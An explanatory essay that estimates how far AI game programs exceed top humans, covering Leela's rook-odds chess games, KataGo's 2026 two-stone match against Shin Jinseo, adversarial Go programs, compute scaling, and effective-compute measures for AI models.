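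### From a rook to rating points

The Jerusalem event's result is the best one to convert into an Elo rating. The games were slow, there was prize money for wins and draws, and the players sat together in a club, which ruled out cheating. Their average rating was 2166. Playing without a rook, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. That is a score of 71%, which corresponds to a lead of 155 Elo points. Leela's performance rating without the rook was therefore 2321, and a player with that rating should have had an even match against it.

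Suppose Leela's rating with all its pieces is L. The rook then makes up for a gap of L − 2321, and Kaufman's 2019 price with his adjustment for strength gives

L − 2321 = 700 × ((L + 2321) / 4000)²

The equation gives Leela a rating of L ≈ 4157, about 1,350 points above Carlsen's 2804. It also has a second solution above 14,000, which makes no sense. With L ≈ 4157, the rook is worth 1,836 points.

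That figure is very uncertain. With only 31 games, the 95% range for the performance rating runs from about 2220 to 2457, which puts L between 3810 and 4690. The value assigned to the rook matters even more. Without the adjustment for strength, which Kaufman said only "feels about right", the rook is worth a flat 700 points and L falls to 3021, 217 above Carlsen. The formula also has no solution for any break-even rating above about 2857, so it gives no value of L for Leela's blitz performance of 2909. Kaufman devised it for rapid games, before anyone had trained a network to give odds.

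The players in Jerusalem add to the uncertainty. Twelve of the 17 were aged between 12 and 23, and young players are often better than their ratings. Leela also performed better against stronger opponents, at 2417 against the titled players. It often allows an early draw by repetition when it is badly behind, and weaker players took the draw while stronger ones played on and frequently lost. A single rating therefore did not predict Leela's scores equally well against all opponents, as ratings are supposed to.

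The conversion therefore puts Leela between 200 and 1,900 points above Carlsen. This range includes the 800 to 1,100 points estimated from the engine lists, but it is too wide to narrow that estimate.

The handicap itself is easier to interpret, as long as the speed of play is stated with it. In classical chess, the top human should need less than a knight to break even, since Carlsen is rated 200 points above the 2600 that Kaufman estimates is break-even at knight odds. In blitz, a rook was not enough for Nakamura, and Xiong needed a queen in exchange for a knight. In bullet chess, where each player has a minute or two, Nakamura drew a match against Leela, which started without its queen.

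## Go: how far programs are ahead of the best professionals

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture them by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, so White gets extra points, called komi, to compensate. Komi is 6.5 points under Japanese and Korean rules, and the half point prevents ties. When the players are unequal in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with two or more stones on the board. By tradition, each rank of difference is worth one handicap stone.

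This makes Go better suited than chess to measuring a gap by handicap. Handicaps are a normal part of Go, and the final score gives the winning margin in points. The steps between handicaps are not quite equal, as antti (2020) explains in *Table*. At the lowest handicap, the weaker player takes Black and White gets no komi, which is worth 6.5 points. A full move is worth twice as much, or 13 points. If Black passes on the first turn of an even game, the players have swapped places, so the komi must change from 6.5 points for White to 6.5 for Black to keep the game even. Two handicap stones give Black one full extra move and also remove the komi, so they are worth 19.5 points, or one and a half moves.

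Handicaps therefore can't simply be added together. If A plays evenly with B when giving B the lowest handicap, and B does the same with C, then A is about 13 points better than C, but the traditional two-stone handicap would give C 19.5 points.

### The AlphaGo ratings

AlphaGo, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, was the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. DeepMind published Elo ratings for four versions. In moha's *Strength as error distribution*, a 2020 Go forum discussion, members quote the last three ratings in round numbers and put the top professionals of those years at around 3700. Lee Sedol's rating in the table, about 3540, comes from Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*.

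| Version | Opponent | Version's rating | Opponent's rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, 2015 | 3150 | 2900 | 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, 2016 | 3750 | 3540 | 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie, 2017 | 4860 | 3700 | 3–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Only programs | 5180 | – | – |

In the second row, the 4–1 score corresponds to a lead of 241 points, close to the 210-point gap between the two ratings. The two figures agree partly because DeepMind used that match to set the scale.

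In the third row, Master is 1,160 points ahead of Ke Jie, who was then the best player in the world. Master also won all 60 of its fast online games against professionals, but a program only 516 points ahead would have a one in 20 chance of doing the same. The games against humans therefore support a lead of roughly 500 points or more, and the evidence that the lead is larger than that comes from games between programs.

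### Why self-play inflates a lead

A program that learns by self-play trains on games against itself. Each new version usually beats the previous one and so gains rating points, as chess engines do on their rating lists. A long training run can repeat this many times.

The opponents in these games are earlier versions of the program, which share the new version's habits and most of its blind spots. The new version partly learns to punish its predecessor's particular mistakes, which people may never make, but the rating formula treats that skill as strength against everyone. This error nearly always favours the newer program, so it adds up over a long chain of versions instead of cancelling out. DeepMind included the matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in its calculation because ratings from self-play alone were unrealistically high.

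The extreme case is KataGo, a free program that learned from scratch by self-play and that most serious players now use for study. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested two of its neural networks, a large one with a self-play rating of 13,489 and a small one rated 7,098. No humans are rated on that scale, so subtracting a professional's 3700 from 13,489 would be meaningless. Even the 6,391-point gap between the two networks is hard to believe, because under the Elo formula the small network would win only about one game in ten thousand trillion. On a set of hard endgame puzzles, without searching ahead, the large network found a correct move 58% of the time and the small one 40%.

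A handicap match avoids most of these problems because it measures the program directly against a person.

### The match of July 2026

Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026, ten years after Lee Sedol's match with AlphaGo. He received a two-stone handicap in each game. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the aim was to show that AI can help people learn to play better, and the organisers chose the handicap and time limits to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

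Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*. These cards are made for home computers, but four of them let KataGo examine a great many positions in 20 seconds. In a game of 290 moves, the program had at most 48 minutes, about a sixth of Shin's five hours.

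Few people in the Go world expected Shin to win the series. KataGo had an overwhelming record when giving two stones to other professionals, and many thought winning one game out of three would be a success for him, according to Korean press reports cited in 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

The first game seemed to confirm this. KataGo surprised Shin with an early move, according to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). Shin counterattacked but did badly in the fighting, and KataGo overcame his two-stone advantage. He resigned after 245 moves, according to *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026).

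In the second game Shin tried only to keep the lead that his two handicap stones gave him. He steered the opening into the "flying knife", one of the longest joseki, which are sequences of corner moves known to give roughly even results. Some of its variations run to 50 moves and fill about a quarter of the board. An even result in the corner would preserve Shin's lead, and KataGo could not outplay him on moves he already knew.

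As a rough estimate, if KataGo would normally make up 19 points at a steady rate over its 145 moves, it would gain 0.13 points a move, so 25 known moves on each side would reduce its gain by about 3 points. The real reduction could be larger or smaller, because KataGo gains most of its points in complicated fights. A human opponent might have left the sequence early, accepting a slightly worse result to keep the position open, but KataGo's training gave it little reason to do that.

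The plan worked in the opening, but Shin said afterwards that the pressure became intense in the middle of the game and for a while he thought he was losing. He found the right move, calculated the endgame accurately and won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours.

KataGo changed its opening for the third game. There was no large fight this time, and both sides mostly marked out territory. At move 80 Shin launched an attack that gave him a large area from the top of the board into the centre, and he won by 11.5 points in 221 moves. He received 250 million won and a car for the series.

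김 (2026), in *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*, quotes Shin as sure that he had narrowed the gap with AI, not that he had beaten it. He also told *The Korea Economic Daily* that nobody can currently beat AI on even terms (quoted in Live in the Future). His claim to have narrowed the gap is hard to check because no earlier world number one had played a comparable series at two stones. The sponsors plan another match next year, which would give a second measurement.

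### What three games can establish

Shin's 2–1 win corresponds to an advantage of 120 Elo points at this handicap. But with only three games, the 95% range runs from 393 points in KataGo's favour to 829 in Shin's. Even with a one-in-five chance of winning each game, he would win the series about one time in ten.

Shin also changed his strategy after the first game, and KataGo varied its openings, so the three games were not repeats of the same test. The later two may be a better guide to what he can do now that he knows how to use the two stones, or KataGo may have had two bad results by chance.

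The series rules out some of the larger claims. If KataGo were so far ahead that Shin had a 5% chance in each game, he would win at least two of the three games in fewer than one series in a hundred. Two stones is therefore roughly the right handicap for the top human at this speed of play, though the true figure could easily be half a move higher or lower.

Two stones may not be the right handicap for professionals in general, because Shin is about 120 rating points ahead of the next player. Estimates of KataGo's lead range from about two stones against the very best professionals at tournament speed to three or four against weaker professionals or in very fast games.

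Live in the Future estimates the gap from the final scores. It values the handicap at 18 points and subtracts Shin's winning margins of 4.5 and 11.5, which would make KataGo 13.5 points better in the second game and about 7 better in the third. It concludes that the gap depends on the style of play. That may be true, but the margins are poor evidence for it. A player with a safe lead will give up a point or two to avoid a complicated fight, so Shin might have won by more if he had needed to. The first game has no margin because he resigned.

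### From two stones to rating points

Most sources agree fairly well about the value of the handicap in points. 羊城晚报 gives the lowest figure, about 17, and KataGo estimated Shin's lead at the start of the third game at 18.5. A student on Go Magic's course got 19 from a Go program, which matches antti's theoretical value of 19.5 minus a half-point komi. Antti got a higher figure, 21.5, by looking for the komi at which KataGo rated a two-stone game as even.

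People describe the same handicap very differently. Lantz, in *go lives*, calls two stones "only a slight advantage", roughly one extra move. Live in the Future compares them to a rook in chess. Converting the handicap from points to Elo could show which description is more accurate, but that requires an estimate of how much each point changes the chance of winning.

One estimate uses KataGo's evaluation of the empty board, which in 2020 gave Black a 44% chance of winning with a komi of 7.5. If Black passed on the first move, the chance fell to 6.2%. In moha's thread, a member, gennan, calculated that this drop equals 430 Elo points, so one and a half moves would be worth about 645 points.

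In the third game of Shin's match, KataGo evaluated his chance of winning from the starting position at 99%, which corresponds to a lead of about 800 Elo points.

The third method uses a curve that gennan fitted to connect professional ratings with amateur ranks. The curve puts the top human at 3750, and each further rank is worth more Elo than the last. On that curve, a player one and a half ranks above the top human would be rated about 4840, a lead of about 1,100 points.

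| Basis of the estimate | Value of two stones in Elo |
|---|---|
| Cost of a pass on the empty board, times 1.5 | 645 |
| KataGo's 99% for Shin at the start of game 3 | 800 |
| gennan's curve, from the top human upward | 1,100 |

If Shin and KataGo are evenly matched when he receives two stones, these figures are also estimates of KataGo's lead over him. If he is a 2–1 favourite with two stones, each estimate should be 120 points lower.

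All three estimates may be too high. The first two come from KataGo's evaluations, which describe games between two copies of KataGo. People make more and larger mistakes, so games involving them are less predictable, and a 19-point head start changes the odds by less. The third depends on the AlphaGo ratings, which are partly based on self-play. Its curve also gives a disputed result for KataGo, which gennan placed level with the best human when it searched about 1,000 positions a move. KataGo's main developer, who posts as lightvector, replied that this was very hard to believe and that he thought the program was already close to AlphaGo Master.

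The result is a lead of perhaps 500 to 1,100 points. This is close to the best chess engines' lead of 800 to 1,100 points over Carlsen on the rating lists. However, the two games' ratings come from separate pools, and the Go match is a much more credible measure of the gap than the chess lists are.

The size of KataGo's lead relative to the range of human skill depends heavily on the unit. On gennan's curve, a near-beginner at 19 kyu is rated 800, which is 2,950 points below the top human, and KataGo's lead is between a sixth and a little over a third of that range. In handicap stones, the same beginner is 28.5 ranks below the top human and KataGo is only 1.5 above, so its lead is about a twentieth of the range. The two fractions differ because a stone is worth far more Elo between strong players, whose games are more predictable, than between weak ones.

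### How well KataGo plays with a handicap

A match at two stones also tests the special skill of playing from behind. The chess bots in the previous section became far better at this once their developers trained them for it.

KataGo has had some training for this, but much less. In some of its self-play games, one side gets up to eight times as much search as the other, and both sides are given this information. The stronger side learns to look for positions where a weaker opponent is likely to make mistakes, while the weaker side learns to keep the game simple. Because both sides use the same network, any trick that works too well soon stops working. KataGo learns general habits this way, but not which errors are typical of humans.

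According to lightvector in moha's thread, even this limited training was worth about 250 Elo points in handicap games against other programs but had barely any effect in even games. He estimated that such training could swing a three-stone match between two programs by 400 to 700 points without changing how well either played in even games. That swing is about as much as the two stones are worth.

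Shin noticed this weakness while playing KataGo. He thought that it was too perfect and that it avoided risky moves with a low chance of success even when it was behind. A version trained on millions of human games might well have been harder for him to play against. His result measures the lead of the version he played, and a program built to give handicaps to people would probably have to give a larger handicap to make the match even.

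### How far KataGo is from perfect play

Nobody can calculate perfect play for a whole game of Go, but it is possible in some endgames. Late in a game, the remaining points often lie in small areas that don't affect each other. A solver can work out each area separately and combine the results to find the exact outcome with best play, even when more than 60 moves remain.

Husna and Müller used such a solver to check KataGo's moves. They began with 22 difficult puzzles from *Mathematical Go*, a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each puzzle, White moves first and can win by exactly half a point. They also used a version of each puzzle that separates the areas more clearly. They made two larger sets, one by playing some of the puzzles out perfectly and the other by using only parts of one puzzle. These sets were easier because many positions had several winning moves. They counted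 a move as correct if it preserved the best possible result.

| Positions | Number | Small network, no search | Large network, no search | Large network, 100 positions searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 40% | 58% | 74% |
| Separated puzzles | 22 | 36% | 62% | 77% |
| From perfect games | 126 | 78% | 94% | 98% |
| Parts of one puzzle | 371 | 96% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

KataGo then played against the solver from the two easier sets, searching 500 positions a move. In the last set, it won every game that it started from a winning position. In the positions from perfect games, it won 90.8% of such games.

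More search did not eliminate the errors. The large network's results improved at first and then got worse as the search grew towards 102,400 positions. In one puzzle, KataGo never chose the only winning move, even after searching more than 200,000 positions. In another, it found a winning move with a small search but switched to a losing move with a larger one. Husna and Müller trace many of the simpler mistakes to long corridors of territory with nearly equal values, which the network had not learned to rank correctly.

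These puzzles are much harder than ordinary endgames, and half a point decides each one. An error that loses the puzzle might lose only one point in a real game that one side is winning by ten. The study also used a network from 2023, and newer ones are stronger. The study proves that KataGo plays imperfectly even when most of the board is settled, but we can't infer from it how many points KataGo loses over a whole game.

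Members of the forum tried to estimate how many stones a perfect player could give KataGo. One of them, Friday9i, played KataGo against itself with different amounts of search, measured how many points each doubling gained, and extended the trend. This gave an estimate of about 3.5 ranks.

The method moha used needs only the spread of the results. Suppose a player loses m points on an average move, with a standard deviation of about m. Over N independent moves, the total loss averages N × m and has a standard deviation of about √N × m. The average total loss is therefore about √N times its standard deviation, or about 12 times for 150 moves per player.

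To find the standard deviation, moha changed the komi by two points in each direction, which moved KataGo's estimate of the winning chances by about 12.5 percentage points. That implies a standard deviation of 4.44 points for each player. Multiplying by 12 gives a loss of about 53 points a game, or roughly 3.8 stones.

The agreement between 3.5 and 3.8 is encouraging, but both figures rest on convenient assumptions. As moha pointed out, errors are not independent, because a player who misreads one large fight will often make several bad moves in it. Both figures also describe KataGo in 2020, with modest amounts of search. If even half of that distance remains, KataGo is further from perfect play than Shin is from KataGo. Professionals used to say that the best of them would need three handicap stones against God, but on these figures they would probably need more.

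A program's distance from perfect play could be almost any size in Elo. Unlike chess, Go has no draws to compress the ratings near the top. As two players approach perfection, their results vary less, and a one-point lead decides more of their games. A perfect player would win every game when ahead by half a point. For this reason gennan assumed that the Elo value of a stone grows without limit near perfect play, so a program two stones weaker than a perfect player could be thousands of Elo points below it.

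### Programs that beat KataGo by playing badly

The Elo formula assumes that each player has the same strength against every opponent. In moha's thread, lightvector warned that Go programs might not fit this assumption, because they occasionally lose a game through a blind spot. Two years later, Tony Wang and colleagues showed how to trigger such failures deliberately.

Researchers trained programs whose only aim was to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. These adversarial programs won over 99% of their games when KataGo played without search and more than 97% when it used some search, according to figures cited by Husna and Müller. The programs won without playing good Go. In the best-known attack, the adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo's network keeps rating the ring as safe until it is too late to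 save, and KataGo loses a large part of the board when the adversary captures it.

People can learn the same trick. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and member of Wang's group, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without computer help during play. His record is a reason to doubt PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, published after Shin's match. Shin's was the first official series win by a professional, but Pelrine had already won more games, and without a handicap.

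KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, several of them from the original group, tested this defence and two others. One trained a program repeatedly against new adversaries, and the other replaced the usual kind of network with a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Some of the defences stopped the old attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three programs in most of their games, usually with another form of the ring.

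KataGo added support for transformers in a major release in 2026. The new networks are stronger for the same amount of computing, but the 2024 result gives little reason to think that the change of design will fix the weakness by itself. In July, Shin won from a two-stone start with ordinary moves, without using the trick.

These results cannot fit on a single rating scale, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs easily beat the adversary. A win rate of 97% would place the adversary about 600 points above KataGo, which is well over 1,000 points above an ordinary amateur. With that rating, the adversary should beat the amateur almost every time. It loses because its trick works only on programs with the right blind spot and its other moves are poor.

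No set of ratings can reproduce such a circle. If the three play equal numbers of games, and each wins 97% against one opponent and 3% against the other, all three score 50% overall. The formula then gives them the same rating and predicts an even game in every pairing, which is wrong by 47 percentage points each time.

KataGo's rating depends on who else is in the pool. If the pool contained only professionals and ordinary programs, KataGo would rank near the top and the ratings would predict their games reasonably well. If many adversaries joined, KataGo's rating would fall without any change in its play and would then underestimate its chances against professionals.

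The same problem affects the word "superhuman". For Go, the claim has to specify an opponent who doesn't know, or doesn't use, the ring. By the formula, Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games put him 458 points above the version of KataGo he played. Shin is a far better player, but he needed a two-stone handicap to win 2–1.

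## Computing power as a unit of capability

Another way to measure a program's lead over the best human is to reduce its computing power until the two play equally well, and report the factor of reduction. A factor of 1,000 means that the program would match the champion with a thousandth of its usual computing power. The range of human skill can be measured in the same unit, as the factor by which a program playing at one human level must increase its computing power to reach a higher one.

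Game programs use training compute once, to produce the neural network, and search compute at every move, to look ahead. Older chess engines have no network to train, so only search compute matters for them.

### One conversion, from rating points to a factor

*Stockfish 8*, an engine from 2016, is the subject of the most useful measurements, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. The experimenter played the engine against a copy with half as much time, recorded how many Elo points the copy lost, and halved the time again, twelve times in all. The starting point was the engine's rating of 3302 on an engine list, at 17.5 million positions per move. Grouping the halvings in fours gives three cuts of 16-fold each:

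| Positions searched per move | Elo points lost | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 97 | 24 |
| 1.1 million to 68,300 | 403 | 101 |
| 68,300 to 4,300 | 899 | 225 |

The engine's rating is 3302, which is 498 points above Magnus Carlsen's 2804. Dividing its computing power by 16 lowers its rating to 3205, and dividing by 16 again lowers it to 2802, almost exactly Carlsen's level. The engine's lead therefore corresponds to a factor of 16 × 16, or 256, in computing power.

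Assuming a fixed number of Elo points per doubling of computing power would have given a very different answer. Computer-chess forums often use 70 points per doubling, which turns 498 points into a factor of about 140. The first halving lowered the rating by only 14 points, and at that rate the factor would be 50 billion. The last halving lowered it by 335, which would make the factor less than 3.

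The choice of unit also changes how the engine's lead compares with the human range. The third cut lowers the engine from Carlsen's level to 1903, the rating of a good club player. In Elo, the gap between the club player and Carlsen (899 points) is nearly twice the gap between Carlsen and the full engine (498). In computing power, the gap between Carlsen and the full engine is larger, a factor of 256 compared with 16 between the club player and Carlsen.

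The factor of 256 depends on the untested assumption that a rating of 2802 means the same on an engine list as it does among people. Games between copies of one program also tend to exaggerate rating differences. If they did so here, each halving lowers the rating by less than the table shows, and the true factor is larger than 256. The Stockfish developers' estimate that version 11 could match the champion with a thousandth of his thinking time also suggests a larger factor, though it concerns a stronger engine.

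### New engines on old machines

The same measurements can be used to estimate how early a computer could have beaten the world champion if its programmers had known what programmers know now. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post from August 2020, estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Garry Kasparov's level on a 486 home computer from 1994. Deep Blue, which beat him in 1997, used 30 processors and 480 special chess chips.

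A year later the sequel measured the engine's speed on old processors directly and moved the date to 1997. Its benchmarks suggest that 1997 is too late for games at tournament speed. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions a second and would have needed 11 seconds to search the 68,300 positions that give a rating of 2802. A 386 from 1989 would have needed a little over a minute, still less than the roughly three minutes Kasparov had for each move. The sequel notes that its matching of speeds to years could be off by a factor of a few for machines this old.

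Ordinary chess engines on home computers reached Kasparov's level in about 2006, so the better algorithms were worth roughly ten years of hardware progress, or a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power. This gain is smaller on the slowest machines, where no algorithm can do much, and for neural-network engines. Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach an Elo rating of 3000.

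The reverse experiment gives an old engine more computing power. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* first tried Rebel 6, a 1990s program, but Stockfish won all 1,000 games, a result too one-sided to measure the gap between them. Stockfish 3, from 2013, was a closer match for Stockfish 13, from 2021, and needed about 32 times the computing power to equal it. Home computers had become 8 times faster over those eight years, and giving Stockfish 3 that speedup closed half of the 379-point gap between the two versions. All of these games were very fast, at 30 seconds or less.

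Cutting the stronger side's computing power until the two sides are even may not give the same factor as boosting the weaker side's. Extra search has diminishing returns, so an old engine may need an enormous boost to match a new one, while the new one needs only a moderate cut to fall to the old one's level. When the weaker side is a person, only the cut is possible, because a human brain can't be sped up.

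### Training compute in Hex and Go

The cleanest results for programs that learn come from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks by self-play on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. An older program plays these boards perfectly, so Jones could set perfect play at zero Elo and measure every network's distance below it, which is impossible in chess.

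Each network's rating rose during training and then levelled off. The best rating any network reached with a given amount of training compute was flat at first, then rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and flattened again at perfect play. During the rise, ten times the compute added 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling, on every board size. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven.

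Jones points out that a very simple game gives almost the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute wins two games in three, an advantage of 120 Elo points, and a player with ten times the compute has an advantage of 400. The gains in Hex were slightly larger. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar scaling in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago.

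Jones also found that training compute and search compute can replace each other. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a Hex program could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to the point where it did not look ahead at all. A compute factor therefore means little unless the reader also knows which kind of compute changed and how much of the other kind the program had.

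AlphaGo Zero shows how much search can matter in Go. DeepMind gave it a rating of 5185 with five seconds a move. Without search, the same network played the move to which it gave the highest probability and had a rating of 3055, about 500 points below Lee Sedol on the same scale. Judging by the speed of DeepMind's training games, AlphaGo Zero could search about 20,000 positions in five seconds, which is about 14 doublings from a single position. The average gain was therefore about 150 points per doubling, although these ratings come largely from games between programs and the gaps between them are probably too large.

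Better methods have also reduced the computing power needed for training. In 2019, KataGo matched ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of the AlphaZero method, with about a fiftieth of the computing power, according to the blog of the trading firm Jane Street. KataGo trained for 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors, while Facebook had used thousands.

### Effective compute

General AI models, such as those behind chatbots, improve through both larger training runs and better methods. Researchers combine the two in effective compute, the amount of computing an older method would have needed for the same result. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains one model in 2025 with 10^25 operations and another in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. Matching the second model with 2025 methods would have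 taken 10^26 operations, so that is its effective compute in 2025 terms. Of the tenfold increase over the first model, a factor of 3 comes from extra computing and a factor of about 3.3 from better methods.

Outsiders rarely have the scaling curves that this calculation needs, so they work from benchmark scores. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and linked them with an S-shaped curve. They then compared the capabilities with the computing power used in training. In its simplest form, such an analysis fits a line:

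capability = a × log₁₀(training compute) + b × years

Here a is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute and b is the yearly gain from better methods. A model built one year later can reach the same capability with b/a fewer orders of magnitude of compute. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed falls by a factor of about six a year, so b/a is about 0.78.

Other estimates differ widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) considers only the models that reached a given level with the least computing power, and contrasts its result with an earlier one by Ho and colleagues. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, retrained small models with each year's public methods and data. From 2019 to 2025, better data reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor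 of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Saving per year | Saving over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, public methods, 2019–2025 | 1.9× | 7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 27× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models on benchmarks | 6× | 216× |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 4,000–216,000× |

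These studies measure different things, so they do not all contradict each other. But a thousandfold gap in effective compute between two models could represent almost four years of progress if effective compute grows sixfold a year, less than two years at MIRI's highest rate, or about eleven years at Patel and Han's.

### Which result the two methods have to match

Effective compute also depends on how "the same result" is defined. It can be defined by benchmark scores or by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before later training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures for the first time, in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both want AI companies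 to use loss in deciding when to slow down. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

Loss can stay almost flat while benchmark scores rise. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Measured by loss, the two models therefore have about the same effective compute. But if better methods cut the compute needed to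 reach a given benchmark score sixfold each year, those methods alone would have raised effective compute more than 100-fold over that period.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026, with the fitted rate rising from 0.022 to 0.156 a year. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz says that companies' figures are hard to compare because they split text into pieces differently.

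Computing power that isn't adjusted for methods has become a poor guide to capability. backslashN (2026) observes in *backslashN's Shortform* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including later training. According to a reply, the largest models could still have used more.

### The human range in effective compute

Ryan Greenblatt's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Redwood Research, 2025) is the most explicit attempt to put people on this scale, though he describes it as more speculative than his usual work. Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, guesses that a tenfold gain in effective compute from better methods gives three times as many copies of the system, each running 1.25 times as fast and performing about 1.2 standard deviations better. A standard deviation measures how widely people in a profession differ. The best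 person in a field of two million is about five standard deviations above the median.

His main evidence is exam results. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.9 on a calculus exam, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's first three reasoning models improved by about one standard deviation each time in programming and mathematics contests, and each step probably took about ten times as much reinforcement learning.

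Two other comparisons give much larger gains. The first uses human brain volume, where one standard deviation is about 12%, so a tenfold increase would be 20 standard deviations. Each of these corresponds to about 0.3 standard deviations of IQ, for a total of 6. Greenblatt lowers this to as little as 2 in some versions, partly because ten times the training compute does not mean a model ten times as large. The second comparison uses AlphaGo Zero, which rose from 2400 to 4000 Elo between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. He estimates that this was a gain of 1.9 standard deviations among Go players for less than three times the compute, or about 4 for a tenfold increase. He settles on 2 to 4 because a single run can make progress look too fast.

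Dividing the five standard deviations between the median professional and the best by each of these rates gives the width of that part of the human range:

| Basis | Standard deviations per tenfold increase | Factor from median to best |
|---|---|---|
| Exams and contests | About 1 | 100,000 |
| Greenblatt's overall estimate | 1.2 | 15,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2–4 | 18–320 |
| Brain size and IQ | 2–6 | 7–320 |

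The highest figure is more than 10,000 times the lowest. If better methods have the same effect as multiplying computing power by six each year, they alone would cover the longest of these distances in about six and a half years and the shortest in about one. Greenblatt gives the exams more weight because they involve the kind of system whose progress he wants to predict. But a standard deviation among people who take the SAT differs from one among professional researchers, and he admits to mixing the two.

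He also doubts that the rate is constant. He expects progress near the level of the best humans to be slower than 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase, because AI has historically taken a long time to cross that part of the range. There he prefers a rule based on rank, in which a tenfold increase improves a system's rank by a factor of 20, for example from 2,000th best in a profession to 100th. He thinks the rank rule predicts progress that is too slow beyond the best human. He guesses that the best Go program anyone could now build with 10^25 operations would have 1,000 to 100 million times the effective compute needed to start beating the best player.

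Greenblatt guesses that AI will gain six orders of magnitude in the first year after it has fully automated AI research. At his rate, systems that began slightly below the best humans would end about six standard deviations above them. At a rate of 1 rather than 1.2, they would end about five above, so the result depends much more on the six orders of magnitude than on the rate. The meaning of a score so far outside the human population is a separate problem.

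Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model uses effective compute to measure a different distance, from AI that can readily perform 20% of all cognitive tasks people do, weighted by economic value, to AI that can perform all of them. His central guess was four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000. This is close to Greenblatt's 15,000, but the two are hard to compare because a system can be better than the best human at many tasks and still fail at others that an average worker finds easy.

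### Why the brain does not supply an anchor

We might be able to place people on the scale directly if we knew how much computing the brain does. The best-known estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. In one method, he counts the signals that pass between brain cells, between 10^13 and 10^15 a second, and allows 1 to 100 operations for each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software.

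The brain's estimated computing power is almost the same for everyone. On the figures above, a brain five standard deviations larger than average has less than twice the average volume, so the estimate cannot distinguish a chess beginner from Carlsen. Their difference in skill comes mostly from what they have learned and how well they use it.

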